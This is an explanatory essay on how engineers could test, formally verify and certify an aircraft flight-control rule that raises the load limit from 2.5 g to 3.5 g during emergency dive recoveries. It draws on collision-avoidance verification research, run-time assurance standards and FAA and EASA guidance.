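A fixed 2.5 g limit is fairly easy to test. Engineers command a harder pull in many conditions and check that the load stays at or below 2.5 g. The dive rule, which raises the limit to 3.5 g when the aircraft cannot recover at 2.5 g, is harder to test. Engineers must show that its guard condition is true exactly when the aircraft needs the higher limit, that the harder pull recovers the aircraft without breaking it, and that the limit returns to 2.5 g at a safe moment.

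Each flight test of the harder pull would take the aircraft beyond limit load and might bend it. The team could instead test the same software with lower limits above an imaginary floor, like the one in the Guardrails flights. Suppose the normal limit is 1.8 g and the raised limit is 2.3 g. In a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, the aircraft needs about 630 m to level out at 1.8 g and 400 m at 2.3 g. A dive that starts 500 m above the floor would therefore trigger the exception, and the team could watch the limit rise and fall again without overloading the aircraft. They would still need ground tests on a spare airframe to find out what 3.5 g does to the structure.

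### Why flight hours are not enough

Suppose the dive rule depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the flaps are out, the wings are iced or the altimeters agree. These can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each new condition doubles the number. Engineers can cover all four combinations of every pair of conditions with only six well-chosen tests. But those tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, or one that depends on timing, as with the false readings on Qantas flight 72.

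Under the rule of three, if N independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of N successes in a row with a failure rate of p is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N.

Showing that fewer than 1% of recoveries fail takes 300 successes in a row. Testing all 1,024 combinations this way takes 307,200 recoveries, or about 1,700 hours of flying at 20 seconds each. A hundred computers running in real time could simulate this in less than a day. Real emergencies are too rare to rely on. If one occurs every million flight hours, a fleet would need to fly 300 million hours to have 300 of them.

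Evidence about false activations builds up faster, because every ordinary flight hour is a trial. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes maximum rates for an automatic ground collision avoidance system in small aircraft. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to its figures.

| Event | Proposed maximum rate | Hours needed without one |
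|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary activation in cruise | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk in cruise | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

The flight tests behind these proposals lasted 61.3 hours. Even with no failures, they could have shown only a failure rate below about one in 20 hours, and they revealed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues concluded that flight and simulator tests alone would probably not be enough, and called for Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs many flights with randomly chosen conditions.

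The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real service. A million simulated dives with a perfect altimeter provide no evidence about dives with a faulty one. If the developers change the software, they have to either show that the earlier results still apply or start counting trials again from zero.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) published a simulated F-16 in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* to give researchers a realistic aircraft for such tests. The full model has 16 variables, 13 for the aircraft's motion and engine and three for its flight controller. Test cases range from holding a speed, which involves only two variables, to recovering from a dive, which involves all 16.

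The dive recovery uses the same roll and 5 g pull as Auto GCAS. The aircraft must not hit the ground, even when researchers shift its centre of gravity or change some of its aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55%. Heidlauf and colleagues wrote a simplified version of the recovery logic for the benchmark, so the benchmark's results do not apply to the real Auto GCAS.

The benchmark also requires the load to stay between −2 g and 9 g. In one simulation, an autopilot that was only supposed to reach and hold an altitude broke the lower limit within half a second. This can happen when the target altitude is too far from the current one. Tests of the dive rule should therefore include routine commands like this one as well as emergencies.

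Heidlauf and colleagues warn that testing a sample of starting conditions can reveal violations but probably cannot guarantee that none remain. They suggest calculating the exact boundary between states the aircraft can recover from and states it cannot. The guard in the dive rule is such a boundary for a much simpler aircraft, described only by height, speed and dive angle. *BEACON* (2024) takes on the more limited task of searching an F-16 ground-avoidance simulation for crashes under five sources of uncertainty.

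Purely random simulation mostly produces flights in which nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search algorithm to choose the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft. The algorithm scores each simulated flight by how close it comes to a failure and how likely its disturbances are, then uses the scores to decide what to try next. Lee, Kochenderfer and Mengshoel applied the method to a prototype system for avoiding mid-air collisions, where it was significantly better than direct Monte Carlo search at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones. The method doesn't need access to the internal state of the system under test, so engineers could use it on a learned controller that nobody fully understands.

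Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) describe a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems and looks for situations in which only one fails. Their paper *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* applies it to ACAS X, which was then being developed to replace the TCAS traffic warning system. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* covers a prototype collision avoidance system for small drones.

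Engineers could apply this comparison to the dive rule by searching for flights that crash with the rule but survive with a fixed 2.5 g limit. Any such flight would show how the exception can do harm, and engineers could start by fixing the causes of the most likely ones. The number of crashes found would not give a crash rate, because the algorithm deliberately looks for unlucky conditions.

### Proving that a failure cannot happen

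Reachability analysis can prove that a system never fails, as long as the aircraft behaves as the analysis assumes. The calculation for emergency landings worked backwards from a safe touchdown, while *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) works forwards from every situation in which another aircraft might appear.

The neural networks in this study tell a pilot to climb, descend or turn. They stand in for large tables of advice that take up too much memory. The analysis of the vertical networks has four steps:

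1. Divide all the possible situations into 653,600 small cells.
2. Find every instruction that a network might give anywhere in each cell.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Repeat until no new cells appear or the aircraft reaches a cell that counts as a near collision.

Steps 2 and 3 overestimate what can happen, so if the calculation never reaches a near collision, the real system cannot either. If it does, the danger may be real or may come from the overestimate.

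The networks passed when pilots accelerated up or down as instructed, and still passed when the acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared (about 0.16 g). The proof failed at 6 feet per second squared, and also when pilots took three seconds to respond. A late climb could carry the aircraft past the intruder just as the network changed its advice to descend, and the advice could keep reversing. A rule that blocked a second reversal restored the proof.

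That rule resembles the latch that keeps the higher load limit in force until the aircraft stops descending. In both cases, logic that looks correct at each moment can fail because it keeps switching back and forth. The proof for the dive rule should therefore cover the latch and the delays in the controls as well as the formula for the guard.

Such a proof looks feasible for a simple aircraft model. Using 100 values each for height, speed, dive angle and load factor gives 100 million cells, or 200 million if each is checked in both normal and recovery modes. The study's horizontal analysis used 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time to find the networks' possible instructions. The dive rule could be quicker to check per cell because its guard is a formula instead of a network. But the F-16 benchmark has 16 variables, so it would need 10³² cells at the same resolution, which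 is too many for any computer to check.

A proof also depends on checking the final software, not just the design it came from. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce a collision avoidance policy and then found thousands of situations in which the networks gave unsafe advice.

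### What standards and regulators require

Existing standards say little about load limits that change with the situation, so a designer mostly has to make the case for one.

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is an industry standard for run-time assurance. The 2021 edition is meant for aircraft with software that is hard to certify, such as a neural network. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the trusted components must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted software would otherwise need.

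F3269 counts any violation of the aircraft's predefined bounds as a failure but allows the bounds to change in flight. A designer could set the bound at 2.5 g in ordinary flight and 3.5 g when the guard is true, so a 3 g pull would comply in the dive but not at 3,000 m. The designer must justify the chosen bounds in the safety assessment. ASTM warns that changing bounds may be imprecise and may need an extra margin. It also requires the designer to prevent harmful jolts when control passes from one component to another.

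Each operating condition needs both a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery that works. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid flight in that condition. The dive rule has no working recovery below 213 m, because even 3.5 g is too little there.

The UK CAA's *OSO 18* sets an operational safety objective for envelope protection in drone operations from the third of six risk levels upwards. At the third level, no single input from the remote pilot in normal conditions may take the drone out of its flight envelope or prevent a timely recovery. From the fourth level, the protection must also handle multiple inputs and emergencies. Applicants must always provide evidence, which the CAA may assess at the third level and always assesses above it.

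A remote pilot therefore could not deliberately exceed the envelope, even in an emergency. An applicant might get permission for a 3 g recovery by defining the envelope to include it when the guard condition is true and showing that the structure can withstand the load. The objective covers only human error, so it does not apply if the applicant shows that the remote pilot is not in the loop. A fully autonomous drone would need a separate justification for its dive rule.

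The roadmap by LeClair and colleagues is an FAA-sponsored proposal, not FAA policy. It would let a ground collision avoidance system act when speed, bank or pitch is outside the autopilot's normal range, and below the autopilot's usual minimum altitude. But it doesn't propose loads above the structural limit, and certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. The manufacturer would write a detailed design standard and ask the FAA to accept it as a way of meeting the rules.

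The roadmap's main measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it.

The numerator of the ratio includes collisions the system cannot prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. The pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately, and the display must show clearly when the recovery has ended and whether the autopilot is still flying.

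The FAA's special conditions for airliners already permit load limits above 2.5 g. The FAA wrote them assuming a pilot at the controls, so an exception made automatically would probably need new special conditions, and the manufacturer would have to supply the supporting evidence.

Rules for machine learning are less settled. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard on developing and certifying machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. A designer would need to check whether either has since become final and whether the regulator accepts it. Both cover how to develop and assure AI, not whether an aircraft may pull 3 g. They would matter if a learned component supplied part of the guard, such as the height of the ground, because the applicant would have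 to show that the component was reliable enough for that job.

The two main regulators also differ on the moral questions involved in ranking requirements. According to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), the FAA excludes the ethical use of AI from its roadmap, while EASA wants developers to consider liability, ethics and the effects on society.

### After an exceedance

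A pilot who has pulled 3 g can tell the mechanics, but an aircraft with nobody aboard has to record the event itself and prevent its next takeoff until somebody has inspected the aircraft. The record must also survive until an engineer reads it, unlike the flight data from United flight 1722.

Inspectors need to know more than the peak load factor. An aircraft at 80% of its maximum weight that pulls 3 g puts a total load on its wings of 2.4 times its maximum weight, which is less than the 2.5 times they carry in a 2.5 g pull at full weight. But the engine mounts carry more load at 3 g, because the engines weigh the same in both cases. The recorder should therefore store the weight, speed, flap position and roll rate along with the load and its duration. It should also store the measurements that satisfied the guard, so that engineers can tell whether the emergency was real.

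Heidlauf and colleagues note that an F-16 that exceeds its load limits may need to be grounded for extensive inspection and servicing. For the dive rule, the manufacturer could define several levels of inspection. A brief pull just above 2.5 g in a light aircraft might need only an engineer's review of the data and a visual check for wrinkled skin, loose fasteners and fuel leaks. A pull near 3.5 g at full weight might require mechanics to open the structure and measure the wings for bending. An authorised person should then approve the aircraft for service.

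The aircraft still has to finish its flight before anyone can inspect it. Once level, it should slow down, avoid hard manoeuvres and land at the nearest suitable place. The designers should probably keep the exception available for another emergency, because a pull that might break a weakened wing is better than a certain crash.

These inspections also test the dive rule. If mechanics find bent parts after a 3 g pull that the manufacturer expected to be harmless, the 3.5 g cap is probably too high. If most records show false emergencies, the guard needs to be improved, even if every aircraft comes back undamaged.

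### A verified fixed limit or a better one

Some engineers would reject the dive rule because nobody can fully verify it. The work of checking a safety system grows exponentially with the system's complexity, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues say that neural networks cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive verification. A fixed limit also has no guard that can fail. The 737 MAX crashes, each of which began with a single faulty sensor, support this caution.

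On the other hand, a verified 2.5 g limit guarantees only that the aircraft will not pull more than 2.5 g, and in the dive from 300 m that limit makes a crash certain. LeClair and colleagues argue that a system that acts only when a crash is already likely just has to fail less often than the pilot would. They point out that the FAA already takes a similar view of TCAS, allowing faults to cause a false command as often as once in 10,000 hours near airports. However, a pilot can question TCAS commands.

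The two limits can be compared using the risk ratio. Suppose one emergency per million flight hours requires more than 2.5 g, so the fixed limit leads to one crash. If the dive rule fails in 10% of those emergencies, it is safer only if it causes fewer than 0.9 crashes per million hours. The roadmap's limit for risky false activations in cruise amounts to 10 per million hours. If more than 9% of them ended in a crash, the dive rule would cause more crashes than it prevented. The roadmap's limit makes more sense for small single-engine aircraft, which have about 100 fatal accidents per million hours in poor visibility, according to FAA guidance that LeClair and colleagues quote.

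By the rule of three, it takes about 3.3 million crash-free hours to show that the dive rule causes fewer than 0.9 crashes per million hours. The manufacturer can collect much of this evidence without risk by running the guard on ordinary flights while preventing it from changing the limit. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log these hours in just over a year. If the guard never became true by mistake in that time, it could not have caused a crash.

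The manufacturer could also verify the simplest parts of the dive rule as thoroughly as a fixed limit. Engineers could prove that the software never commands more than 3.5 g, never commands more than 2.5 g unless the guard is true, and always restores the normal limit once the aircraft is level. They could not prove that the sensor readings are correct, so the case for the exception would depend on the fleet trial. If the trial produced too many false emergencies, the manufacturer should keep the fixed limit and rely on starting recoveries earlier.
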